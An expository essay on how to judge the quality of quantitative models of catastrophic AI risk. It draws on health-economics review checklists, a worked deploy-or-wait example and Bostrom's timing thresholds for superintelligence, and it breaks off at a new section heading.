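# Quality criteria for quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk

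## What these models are and what their structure decides

Quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk estimate the probability or expected size of very large harms from artificial intelligence. Much of the work so far concerns attacks with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down. Some models only estimate the risk, while others also weigh it against AI's possible benefits and produce recommendations for governments or developers.

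A risk-estimation model outputs only a probability or an expected amount of harm. A decision model compares strategies, the courses of action open to the decision-maker, by the value of their expected outcomes. The two are easy to confuse because a decision model usually contains a risk estimate.

### Estimating a risk

Risk-estimation models came to AI from engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of a now standard technique, which breaks a disaster into smaller events, gives each a probability, and combines the probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies this idea to AI and divides risk modelling into two parts. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard (the source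 of the risk) to a harm, and risk estimation assigns the scenario a likelihood and a severity.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, write the second half as a product of three terms:

$$R = F \times P \times H$$

$F$ is how many times a year something starts the chain of events, $P$ is the probability that the chain runs to its end, and $H$ is the harm if it does. If there are several separate scenarios, a modeller calculates $F \times P \times H$ for each and adds the results. For example, suppose that 20 criminal groups each try a certain kind of cyberattack 5 times a year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim 10 million dollars. Then $F$ is 100, $P$ is 0.02, $H$ is 10 million dollars, and the expected damage is 20 million dollars a year.

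Murray and colleagues do this twice, once for attackers without AI and once for attackers who have a language model of a given ability. The difference between the two results is the "uplift" from AI. Experts give each input as a best guess with a range around it, and a computer then runs the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). This produces a spread of possible damages, which shows the chance that yearly losses exceed a given sum. Other models in the family output only a probability. For instance, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model multiplies the chances of six successive steps towards an existential catastrophe.

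### Choosing between strategies

A decision model needs a different formula. For each strategy $a$ in a list $A$, it multiplies the probability of every outcome $o$ under that strategy by the outcome's value $U(o)$, adds the products, and picks the strategy with the largest total:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o), \qquad a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} EU(a)$$

The total is the strategy's expected utility. Unlike a risk estimate, this calculation requires a list of strategies and a scale of value that covers good outcomes as well as bad ones.

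Health economists have used models of this kind the longest. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* explains that these models guide the choice of treatment for a group of patients by expected benefits and costs, commonly over a lifetime. Many are Markov models, in which patients move at regular intervals between states such as "well", "ill" and "dead", and each state has a cost and a benefit. The usual unit of benefit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality, with 1 for full health and 0 for death. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. As above, the preferred option is the one with the highest expected net benefit. *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management* explains that analysts can express net benefit in either money or QALYs.

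The same method has been applied to AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, to arrive. He uses QALYs to weigh the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe against the chance of dying anyway while waiting, and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. A risk-estimation model could not support that conclusion or its opposite, because it does not weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of waiting.

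### Structure and parameters

Both kinds of model have parameters and a structure. Parameters are numerical inputs, such as a yearly death rate or the cost of an attack. The structure consists of the entities and events the model includes and the relationships between them, which together determine how the parameters affect the results. Jackson and colleagues use the word "architecture" for the choices a modeller makes before estimating any parameter, and warn that these choices are hard to revisit.

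A model's parameters and its structure can both be uncertain. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, a glossary for people who write medical guidelines, attributes parameter uncertainty to measurement error or missing evidence. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model captures the key features of what it represents. An analyst can explore parameter uncertainty by running one model over a range of values, but needs at least two models with different structures to explore structural uncertainty.

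The choice of a model's structure can matter a good deal. A model of coronary artery disease might put all patients in one state or split them into high-risk and low-risk states. *Using Parameter Constraints to Choose State Structures in Cost-Effectiveness Modelling*, which studies that choice, notes that different structures have changed the recommended decision in models of breast cancer and chickenpox vaccination.

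### A small example: deploy or wait

The mechanism is easiest to see in an invented model small enough to work by hand. A government must decide whether to allow a powerful AI system to be deployed today or make its developer wait. Everyone alive at deployment benefits if it goes well and dies if it goes badly. The model has two outcomes for a typical citizen, worth 1 if she lives to enjoy the benefits and 0 if she does not.

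Three numbers go in:

- Deployment today carries a 10% chance of catastrophe.
- Safety research halves that chance every two years.
- The citizen has a 1.5% chance each year of dying from ordinary causes.

The last of these is a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. With a constant yearly hazard $h$, the chance of still being alive after $t$ years is $(1-h)^t$, so 86% of citizens survive a ten-year wait. The value of deploying after $t$ years is the chance of living that long times the chance that deployment then goes well:

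$$V(t) = 0.985^{\,t} \times \left(1 - 0.10 \times 2^{-t/2}\right)$$

Suppose the modeller omits ordinary deaths, leaving only the second factor, and compares two strategies, deploying today and waiting ten years. Waiting scores 0.997 and deploying today scores 0.900, so waiting is better. Including ordinary deaths lowers the score for waiting ten years to 0.857, which makes deploying today the better of the two. But the government could also wait two years, which scores 0.922, so deploying today is no longer the best strategy once that option is included.

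| Strategy | Ordinary deaths left out | Ordinary deaths included |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy today | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Wait two years | 0.950 | 0.922 |
| Wait ten years | 0.997 | 0.857 |

Nobody revised an input along the way. One missing event turned "deploy" into "wait", and one missing strategy turned "wait" into "deploy". (If the government may choose any length of wait, the best is about two and a half years, though it scores barely more than two.)

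More research on the 10% figure might not have helped either. If one expert put today's chance of catastrophe at 6% and another put it at 14%, the version with ordinary deaths and only two strategies would recommend deploying today at both estimates. With the two-year wait added, the model would recommend against deploying today, again at both estimates. The experts' wide disagreement would matter more with other numbers, but here the answer depends on which strategies are listed. A reviewer who checked only the inputs would have passed all of these versions.

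### The four parts of a structure

Four parts of a decision model do most of this work, and each has a question to answer.

A model's perspective specifies whose costs and benefits are counted and whom the advice is meant to serve. In the example, it was the citizens alive today. If the government also counted people born during the wait, and births made up for deaths, ordinary mortality would no longer shrink the number of people who benefit. The ten-year wait would then be the better choice, as it appeared to be when the modeller forgot the deaths, but this time for a defensible reason.

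A model can identify the best strategy only among those it compares, so it will miss any better option that was left out. The strategies should include rules that depend on what people learn later, such as "wait until the system passes a certain test", and not only fixed dates.

Events are things that may or may not happen and that the decision-maker does not choose. This part of the model sets out which events can happen, in what order, and how one changes the chance of another. The example includes catastrophe and ordinary death but no rival country that might deploy its own system during the wait. Listing the possible events is unusually hard for AI. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the central limitation of current risk analysis is that analysts cannot fill in the "catastrophic event space", the set of large harms to which they could assign probabilities.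 Leaving out an event that nobody has thought of has the same effect on the calculation as giving it a probability of zero.

The utility scheme must specify how much each outcome is worth and how the model adds values across people and over time. The example's scheme is crude because it gives a citizen who dies in the ninth year of the wait a score of 0, the same as one who dies in a catastrophe today, even though the first lives nearly nine years longer. A scheme in QALYs would count those years. Many schemes also apply discounting, which gives later benefits less weight. With a yearly discount rate $r$, a benefit $t$ years away counts for $1/(1+r)^t$ of its value now. At 3%, a QALY ten years away counts for 0.74 and one a century away for 0.05, so even a low rate can give the distant future almost no weight in a model.

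Some authors draw the boundary elsewhere. *Critical assessment of uncertainty in economic evaluations on influenza vaccines*, for example, lists perspective and discount rate under "methodological" uncertainty, separate from structure and parameters. These are still like structural choices, because a modeller has to make them and no clinical trial or incident report will show that a perspective was wrong.

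### What a risk estimate leaves open

Every version of the deploy-or-wait model had the same 10% risk estimate for deploying today, but the recommended action differed between versions. A risk estimate alone is not enough to choose an action, because it leaves out the downsides of the alternatives and the benefits of each option.

A common way around this is to fix a threshold in advance. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues sketch a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers model the risk and regulators compare the result with a level that society has agreed to tolerate. They deliberately leave policymakers to set that level. A threshold does produce a decision, but the judgement about how much risk is acceptable comes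 from outside the model. And a threshold set without considering the downsides of the alternatives can rule out the least bad option.

None of this makes risk-estimation models inferior, because a model is good or bad only for a given question. The method of Murray and colleagues suits estimating how much expected cyber damage would rise if attackers had a certain AI system, and they don't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. Bostrom's model likewise considers only people who already exist. In the note that opens the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set aside the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist, and that other important factors would bear on which timeline is best all things considered. Quoting his result as the answer to that larger question misuses the model,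 even if every number in it is right.

### Why quality criteria matter now

Until recently, a poor model of AI risk misled mainly its readers, but regulators have begun to ask for such models. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced AI models, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to model each systemic risk they identify with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". They must then estimate the risk's probability and severity, decide whether it is acceptable, and go ahead only if it is. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" instead of a number.

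The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" but names no method. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to tell which measures qualify or how to settle competing claims. It proposes three tests: a measure should be technically feasible, proportionate to its burden, and open to independent scrutiny. These tests are sensible, but they would reveal a missing strategy only if reviewers already knew to look for one.

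Similar demands exist outside Europe. Jackson and colleagues list California's SB 53, which concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, New York's RAISE Act, and the commitments that 16 AI developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit. They find that such frameworks largely leave the methods of assessment undefined, and that there is currently no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. One difficulty is that the engineering tradition assumes analysts can list the ways a system may fail, which is reasonable for a reactor but much less so for a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended environment. Researchers have not agreed on a form of model either. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks all have their uses, but when two groups model the same scenario in different forms, their results are hard to compare.

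Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on these matters, and its suggestions for judging a model's quality remain unsettled. Health economists faced a similar problem earlier, when public bodies began to rely on models to decide which treatments to pay for. They responded with review checklists, the best known of which is by Philips and colleagues.

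## Review checklists from health economics and decision analysis

A company that wants a public health service to pay for its drug usually submits a decision model as evidence. The company builds the model, decides what to leave out, and makes money if the service agrees to pay. Australia began to require such evidence from drug companies in 1993, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) now relies on it when advising the health service in England. Officials need a way to check a company's model without having to trust the company, even if the model may be sound. Weinstein, O'Brien and colleagues (2003), members of a task force that wrote guidelines for modellers, gave a similar reason for their work, saying that people in government and industry who use models need scientific criteria for judging them.

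As guidelines for decision-analytic models multiplied, they sometimes disagreed. Philips, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004), in *Review of guidelines for good practice in decision-analytic modelling*, examined 222 papers for NICE and merged 15 sets of guidance into one checklist. Where the guidance conflicted, the team chose one position and explained why. Checklists differed even on basic items. Only three of the seven compared in *Reporting guidelines for modelling studies* include a clear statement of the decision problem. A journal version of the Philips review, *Good Practice Guidelines for Decision-Analytic Modelling in Health Technology Assessment*, followed in 2006 and notes that the field had no agreed standard for a good model.

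The Philips checklist has three parts, which cover structure, data and consistency. Reviewers answer each question with a tick, a cross or "not applicable" and add comments, but Philips and colleagues warn them not to count up the ticks as a score. The team tried the checklist on three models from NICE's appraisals, which dealt with cervical cancer screening, the drug interferon beta for multiple sclerosis, and the prevention and treatment of influenza. Their notes show how models can fail the criteria in practice.

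### Structure

The first item is the decision problem. A reviewer asks whether the modellers say what decision the model is for, what they want to maximise, and who will decide. A reviewer who doesn't know what the decision is can't judge much else in the model. The multiple sclerosis model failed because the modellers did not clearly state the problem, the objectives or the scope.

The next item covers perspective and scope. Modellers should state whose costs and benefits they count and use inputs that match. A model with a stated health-service perspective would fail if its main result included patients' lost wages. Philips and colleagues do not recommend any one perspective, because the choice depends on who will use the model. Under the same item, modellers may omit an event if they have no reason to expect it to differ between strategies, but the lack of a statistically significant difference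 in a trial is not enough to justify this, because the cut-off for significance is arbitrary.

The rationale item covers the reasons for the model's structure. The reviewer asks which theory of the disease the model rests on, what evidence supports it, whether the modellers considered competing theories, and whether they justified each causal link. The multiple sclerosis model did badly on this item too. The disease often comes and goes, but in the model disability worsened at a constant rate for up to 20 years, and the model appeared to leave out death.

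The older guidelines disagreed about how far the available data should shape a model's structure. One recommended that people build models only when they can specify or estimate the options, outcomes and probabilities. Philips and colleagues reject this because decisions have to be made whether or not the data exist. They argue that the structure should reflect the essential features of the disease, and that missing data may at most narrow the model's scope. This matters a great deal for AI, where a model limited to well-measured events would contain very little.

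Structural assumptions need to be visible, defended and reasonable for the decision at hand. The cervical screening model assumed a constant risk of cancer from age 18 to 64, which an expert reviewer questioned as too simple. It was also based on an earlier published model, with no discussion of whether that model's structure was the right one.

For strategies, the reviewer checks whether the modellers define each option clearly, evaluate all feasible and practical options, and justify any they exclude. The decision-maker's existing opinions, current practice and a lack of data should not limit the list, although at least one option should represent current practice. A model fails this item if it omits a feasible option without a reason. In the deploy-or-wait example, the version without the two-year wait would fail.

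The time horizon must be long enough to capture the important differences between the options. For most health models, that means the patients' whole lives. One reviewer failed the influenza model because it followed patients for 21 days at most and ignored any longer effects of vaccination or illness. A lack of long-term data does not excuse a short horizon. Modellers should also distinguish between how long the model runs, how long the treatment lasts, and how long its effect lasts, which are easy to confuse.

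The remaining structural items are more technical. The type of model should suit the problem. A decision tree works for a few events in sequence, while a Markov model suits an illness in which patients move back and forth between states. The states should reflect the biology of the disease. If the model moves in time steps, each step (or "cycle") should be the shortest period over which symptoms or the underlying illness are expected to change. A yearly step chosen only because patients visit the clinic once a year fails this requirement if the disease can change within weeks.

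Several older guidelines also recommended simplicity. Philips and colleagues left it out of their checklist because they considered complexity neither good nor bad if the disease and the decision require it.

### Data

Many of the data items assume that clinical trials exist, but some apply to any model. Modellers should search for evidence systematically and put most effort into the parameters that most affect the result, even if that means a quicker search for the rest. They fail if they choose one source over another without saying why, or never assess the quality of their data. Where they rely on expert opinion, they should say whose it was and how they obtained it. The influenza model used expert opinion to score the side effects of treatment, but the method was not described. Philips and colleagues also object to procedures that force experts to agree, because the disagreement is part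 of the uncertainty the model should show.

Another item covers the arithmetic that turns published figures into the model's inputs. Suppose a study finds that 20% of patients die within five years. Dividing by five gives 4% a year, but a yearly risk of 4% kills only 18.5% over five years. The correct figure is

$$1-(1-0.20)^{1/5} \approx 4.4\%$$

The same slip is easy to make with a forecast such as "a 20% chance of catastrophe within five years".

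A related check is whether the model applies a half-cycle correction. If 100 of 1,000 people die during a year, counting the people alive at the start gives 1,000 life years, and counting those alive at the end gives 900. Most deaths happen between those two points, so a modeller normally uses the midpoint, 950, or explains why not.

The reviewer checks that the modellers combined trial results on treatment effects by a recognised method and explained how they extrapolated the results of short trials into the future. A model fails if the modellers assume that a benefit continues after treatment ends and never test another assumption. Quality-of-life weights need a source and must suit the decision. The first draft of the checklist also had questions about costs, but the team dropped them after its expert advisers pointed out that such questions belong in general guides to economic evaluation.

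The reviewer then checks whether the model's inputs are single values or distributions. This choice affects the estimate as well as the range around it. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is either 1% or 9%, with equal probability. The average is 5%, and a model that uses 5% gives a 36% chance of getting through 20 years without a catastrophe. But the true chance is the average of the two cases, 82% and 15%, which is about 48%. Whenever a model is non-linear in this way, using average inputs biases the result. Philips and colleagues therefore prefer probabilistic analysis, such as a Monte Carlo simulation.

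The last data item separates four kinds of uncertainty: parameter, structural, methodological and heterogeneity. Methodological uncertainty concerns the analytical steps, such as how to combine several trials. Heterogeneity means real differences between groups of patients, which call for separate runs of the model. Modellers should deal with all four or justify leaving one out. The multiple sclerosis model covered none of them, and the cervical screening model covered all but structural uncertainty, which matters most when the structure is borrowed.

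### Consistency

To judge internal consistency, the reviewer looks for evidence that the modellers tested whether the mathematics works, for instance by setting inputs to zero or extreme values and checking that the results change as they should, or by rebuilding the model in other software. The influenza model did well on most items, but there was no sign of any such test.

External consistency means that a model's results fit with other knowledge. Modellers should explain surprising results and differences from earlier models. They can also compare an intermediate result with figures they did not use directly as inputs. For instance, a cervical screening model should predict roughly the number of precancerous lesions recorded in national statistics. Leaving a mismatch unexplained counts as a failure, though the mismatch alone does not invalidate the model.

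Philips and colleagues ask that others be able to revise a model as evidence arrives, but they do not require the model to predict the future. Some older guidelines required tests of predictive accuracy, and others called such tests valuable but not essential. The argument against requiring them is that a model can use only what people know at the time of the decision, and the real programme may run under conditions that differ from the model's assumptions. The revision standard suits models of catastrophes that have never happened, but it puts more weight on the other checklist items.

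### Later guidance on building, reporting and testing models

In 2012 ISPOR, the International Society for Pharmacoeconomics and Outcomes Research, and the Society for Medical Decision Making published seven joint reports on good modelling practice, three of which concern model structure. The report on conceptualising a model recommends that modellers write down the problem, with help from clinicians, patients and decision-makers, before they choose a type of model to represent it. This order makes it harder for modellers to change the problem to suit a technique they already prefer.

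The report on uncertainty distinguishes chance from other kinds of uncertainty. Chance is not one of the four kinds in the Philips list. Two people may face the same 1.5% yearly risk of death, yet one dies and the other lives. More research on the death rate would not remove that difference, but it would reduce doubt about whether the rate is 1.5% or 2%. The report on transparency and validation calls for two documents: a plain description anyone can read and a technical one detailed enough for an expert to reproduce the model. It also lists five kinds of validity, from whether experts find the model plausible to whether it predicts later events.

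CHEERS, the Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards, has a narrower purpose, which is to set out what authors should report. Its 2022 version has 28 items. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence* describes compliance as providing a minimum of transparency and reproducibility. The item on comparators is typical: authors should describe the strategies they compare and say why they chose them. An author who compares two poor strategies can satisfy it by describing them and giving a reason for the choice. The Philips question on whether the modellers evaluated all feasible options is much harder to satisfy.

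(The extension by Elvidge and colleagues, CHEERS-AI, adds ten items for medical products that contain AI, such as software that reads X-rays. It has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.)

Two other tools concern testing. Verification means checking that the calculations do what the model's description says, and validation means checking that the model represents the world well enough for its purpose. TECH-VER, which Büyükkaramikli and colleagues published in 2019, lists verification tests for each stage of a model, from inputs to results. The tester starts without reading the formulas, for example by setting every death rate to zero and checking that no patients die in the model. The tester reads the formulas only if a test fails, to find the error.

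AdViSHE, a validation questionnaire, has 13 questions about how modellers checked their model's concept, data, computer program and results. Its developers settled the wording over five rounds of expert consultation, finishing in 2014. The modellers fill it in themselves, which saves later users from repeating work, but those users must then rely mainly on the modellers' own account of the checks.

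### Decision quality and requisite models

Decision analysts mostly worked with the people who had to decide, whereas health economists wanted outsiders to be able to judge a finished model. Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who gave decision analysis its name, insisted on separating the quality of a decision from its outcome. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has made a bad decision with a good outcome. Philips and colleagues cite a similar point from the health literature, that no gold standard exists at the moment of choice for testing whether a recommendation is right, so people can only examine how the decision-maker arrived at it.

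Howard's approach therefore lists the elements of a good decision, usually six: a suitable frame, creative and feasible alternatives, reliable information, clear values, sound reasoning, and commitment to act. A decision is only as good as its weakest element, so a careful estimate of risk cannot make up for a poor list of alternatives. Most of these elements roughly match items in the Philips checklist. Commitment is missing, probably because a health service that approves a drug can normally be relied on to pay for it. It is less certain that a government that announces a ten-year pause in AI development will maintain it.

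Lawrence Phillips, a British decision analyst who had no part in the Philips checklist, addressed how detailed a model should be. In 1984 he called a model "requisite" when its form and content are just sufficient to settle the problem. The people who face the decision build the model with an analyst, look at the results, and revise whatever feels wrong. They stop when further work gives them no new insight.

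By this test, the deploy-or-wait model needed to include the two-year wait but not finer dates, because choosing dates more finely hardly changed the score. Phillips's test also makes the older guidelines' praise of simplicity somewhat more specific, because it makes the right amount of detail depend on the particular decision.

If everyone in the room has overlooked the same event, nothing will feel wrong and the test will end the work too early. A company that models its own product has even less reason to keep looking. An outside reviewer with a checklist can help catch such omissions, so the two traditions are better used together.

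### How well checklists work

There is little evidence on these checklists. In the trial by Philips and colleagues, two of the checklist's authors applied it to three models, and a modelling expert reviewed the same models without it, as if refereeing for a journal. The two who used the checklist reached similar overall judgements but differed on individual questions. They interpreted "justified" differently, and one of them already knew one of the diseases well.

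On the screening and influenza models, the reviewers using the checklist found every major concern about the modelling methods that the expert found. Only the expert noticed that the influenza model compared each treatment with no treatment instead of with the next best option, which can make an expensive treatment look like good value. In an invented example, a vaccine costs £1,000 and gains 0.10 QALYs, while a drug costs £3,000 and gains 0.14. Compared with no treatment, the drug costs about £21,400 per QALY. Compared with the vaccine, it costs an extra £2,000 for an extra 0.04 QALYs, or £50,000 per QALY. The checklist has no question about this because Philips and colleagues left such matters to general guides. They also state that a test with three models and three reviewers does not validate the checklist.

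Agreement was poorer in a larger test that used a language model as the reviewer. ChatGPT-4o answered 26 questions based on CHEERS about each of 110 published papers, giving a reason and a quotation every time. Eight informatics students and faculty members, after about five and a half hours of training, graded its answers for accuracy and support, with two people to each paper. The two gave the same grade 75% of the time, which sounds respectable. But about 83% of all grades were the top one, so people handing out grades at random in those proportions would have agreed about 70% of the time. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

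$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \approx \frac{0.75 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} \approx 0.16$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each reviewer's average score against the other seven was between 0.07 and 0.24. Agreement was low partly because some items join two requirements with "and", and a paper can meet one but not the other. The reviewers were also not specialists in health economics, so experts might have agreed more often.

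The stricter of the two graders gave the top grade to 72% of the language model's answers, and the more lenient one gave it to 94%. None of the answers contained invented facts about the papers. The model did best on topics that authors describe in standard terms, such as uncertainty analysis, and badly on topics they discuss indirectly, such as effects on different social groups. These figures may be slightly too high, because the graders could see the model's answers while forming their own judgments.

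In a November 2025 conference abstract, *Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?*, Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues tried something closer to TECH-VER. They had OpenAI's o4-mini run 13 checks from NICE's list on a spreadsheet model of asthma treatment. In one check, all quality-of-life weights were set to zero and the asthma model had to return zero QALYs. The asthma model passed 12 of the 13 checks, and the one failure occurred because a user had not fully updated a table. However, the asthma model had already passed NICE's normal review, and nobody planted errors for the system to find. The result suggests few false alarms on one model but doesn't show how many real mistakes the system would catch. Several of the authors work for the company Value Analytics Labs, and three work at NICE.

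Systematic reviews show what modellers commonly leave out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of the Methods and Quality of Economic Evaluations*, applied the Philips checklist to 17 studies of AI-assisted cancer screening and diagnosis. The gaps included missing half-cycle corrections, data quality checks and subgroup analyses. When Elvidge and colleagues piloted CHEERS-AI on nine published evaluations, they found five items that none of the evaluations reported adequately. They attributed this to the evaluations rather than the checklist, and kept the items. That is reasonable for a new standard, but it shows that a low score can result from a demanding checklist as well as from a bad model.

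### Documentation and truth

An obvious criticism of these checklists is that they reward good documentation. A modeller can state the perspective, describe the assumptions, cite a source for every number, and still have the wrong model. The Philips checklist partly supports this criticism. In its amended version, 14 of the 23 questions about structure are mainly about whether the modellers have stated, defined, described or justified something. A company could pass those by improving its documentation without changing its model.

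Defenders of checklists can reply that nobody can criticise an assumption they can't see. The multiple sclerosis model was so poorly written up that one reviewer left many questions unanswered, but its constant rate of decline was visible, so the reviewer and any reader could object to it. Philips and colleagues hoped only to identify models that fail very basic tests, and never claimed that a pass proves a model right. They also warned that rigid rules might push researchers towards easy questions with plenty of data and lead officials to reject valuable models that use new methods.

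The other nine structural questions concern substance, such as whether the horizon is long enough and whether the modellers evaluated every feasible option. The reviewers found these questions the hardest. One reviewer ticked the box for options in the influenza model but remarked that, although the list seemed complete, it was difficult to tell without knowing the disease. Philips and colleagues conclude that a general checklist cannot settle whether a model's structure is appropriate.

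So the reply works only in part. Failing a checklist is good evidence of a problem, but passing one is weak evidence of quality unless the reviewer knows the subject. This is a serious limitation for catastrophic AI risk, where specialists disagree about the basic mechanisms and none of them has seen the event. One way around it is to ask fewer questions like "is this justified?" and more that a reviewer can answer by changing the model. For example, the reviewer can add a two-year wait that the modellers left out and see whether the recommendation changes, rather than ask whether they had a good reason to omit it. This requires access to the working model, so transparency has a practical use beyond meeting a checklist requirement.

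### From health models to AI models

*Ten recommendations for modelling cost effectiveness of screening* (Mandrik, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) is a recent precedent for adapting a general checklist to a difficult subject. It provides a separate list for screening because the general ones did not fit it well. Screening models have several problems that AI risk models share in some form. Screening programmes vary in who is tested, how often and with what test, so the number of possible strategies is very large. The early stages of a disease are often unobservable, so modellers have to assume how it would progress without screening. Screening can also harm healthy people.

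An international group of modellers, economists and policy specialists agreed on the list, except for one expert who disagreed with three of the ten recommendations. Reviewers may answer "can't tell", which is better than marking an item as met when they lack the knowledge to judge it.

The table below restates the structural items of the Philips checklist as questions about an AI risk model. Most of the questions assume a decision model. A reviewer of a risk-estimation model can skip the row on strategies unless someone uses the estimate to recommend an action.

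| Item in the Philips checklist | Question for an AI risk model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision problem and decision-maker | What decision is the model for, and which government, company or other body can make it? | Carries over |
| Perspective and scope | Whose costs and benefits count, and do they include people not yet born? | Needs change: health models usually take the group of patients as given |
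| No omission of events merely for lack of statistical significance | None | No counterpart in AI: no trial has compared strategies by how often catastrophe follows |
| Rationale for the structure | Which rival accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe did the modellers consider, and does the recommendation hold under each? | Needs change: there is no accepted theory to match the biology of a disease |
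| Structural assumptions | Do the modellers state and defend each assumption, including which events they treat as independent? | Carries over |
| Strategies and comparators | Does adding an intermediate delay, or a rule that depends on test results, change the recommendation? | Needs change: "current practice" is unsettled and may not last |
| Type of model | Can this type of model represent events whose order matters, such as a rival's deployment during a pause? | Carries over |
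| Time horizon | Does the model run long enough to capture both the harm from a catastrophe and the benefits lost by waiting? | Needs change: a patient's lifetime is no natural end point if later generations count |
| Disease states and pathways | Do the model's states mark real changes in danger, such as the loss of the ability to shut a system down? | Needs change: the states must come from a causal account of AI risk |
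| Cycle length | Are the steps short enough that two events whose order matters rarely fall in the same one? | Needs change: AI has no natural history to set the pace |
| None | Does the choice of strategy affect who is born, and how many people are alive when the benefits arrive? | No counterpart in the checklist |
| None | Could a later government or a rival abandon the strategy, and what happens in the model if they do? | No counterpart in the checklist |

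## Perspective: whose costs and benefits the model counts

A sound decision model has a stated perspective, includes every cost and benefit within that perspective, and is used only for conclusions that apply to it. A reader can quickly check whether the perspective is stated. The other two requirements take more work to check, because a modeller can state a perspective, omit many of the costs and benefits that belong to it, and then present the result as if it applied to everyone.

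### Perspectives in health economics

Health economists mostly choose among three perspectives. A payer's perspective counts only costs to the insurer or public health service. A health-sector perspective adds what patients pay out of pocket. A societal perspective also includes effects outside medicine, such as lost wages and unpaid care by relatives.

The choice of perspective can reverse a result. Suppose a hospital starts sending patients home early after an operation, and they recover just as well. For each patient, the insurer saves $3,000, the patient spends $500 on medicines that the hospital would have supplied, and a relative loses $3,500 in wages to look after them. The change saves $3,000 from the payer's perspective and $2,500 from the health sector's, but it costs society $1,000.

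In 2016 the US Second Panel on Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine recommended that analysts report results from both the health-sector and the societal perspective. It also recommended an "impact inventory", a table of possible consequences that shows which ones an analysis includes. If the row for unpaid care is blank, readers can see that the analysis excludes it, even if the modeller never mentions it in the text.

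A modeller of catastrophic AI risk has to decide whether to count costs and benefits to foreigners and future generations. Health economists can usually ignore both groups, because a hip operation in Leeds poses no danger to anyone in Peru and has no bearing on whether humanity survives.

### Bostrom's go/no-go model

The simplest model in Bostrom's paper on superintelligence compares launching it now with never launching it. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting perspective, which counts only people who already exist, and asks which strategy gives them more years of life on average. His timing models add later launch dates.

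Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years. This is roughly global life expectancy, about 73, minus the median age of the world's population, a little over 30. After a successful launch, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That risk is about 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

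$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{that is,} \quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

The general version uses hazard rates. If the yearly hazard of death is constant at $m$, life expectancy is $1/m$. Let $m_0$ be the hazard without superintelligence and $m_1$ the hazard after a successful launch, and let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be weights for the quality of life in each case. Launching is better when $(1-x)\,q_1/m_1$ is larger than $q_0/m_0$, which rearranges to

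$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

The 97% threshold depends heavily on how much life people stand to gain. If superintelligence did nothing about ageing and success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

### One person or one country

An average over everyone alive can hide large differences between people. For example, a 20-year-old might have 60 years left and an 80-year-old 9. If success would leave both with 1,400 years, the young person gains from a launch at any risk below 96% and the old person at any risk below 99%, so they hardly disagree. If success would add only 20 years to each life, the thresholds are 25% for the young person and 69% for the old person. At a risk of 30%, a launch would then raise the population's average life expectancy but shorten the young person's. Bostrom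 acknowledges such conflicts and says that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure.

His calculation also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. He mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but the paper doesn't address that question, which matters a good deal when a government makes the decision. Suppose a country with 4% of the world's people launches superintelligence and only its own citizens get the 1,400 years, while a catastrophe would kill everyone everywhere. If the government counted only its own citizens, it would accept any risk below 97%. If it counted everyone in the world, average life expectancy after a success would be about 94 years, and the threshold would fall to 58%. It would therefore be misleading for the government to present the 97% as a result for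 humanity.

### What a government should spend

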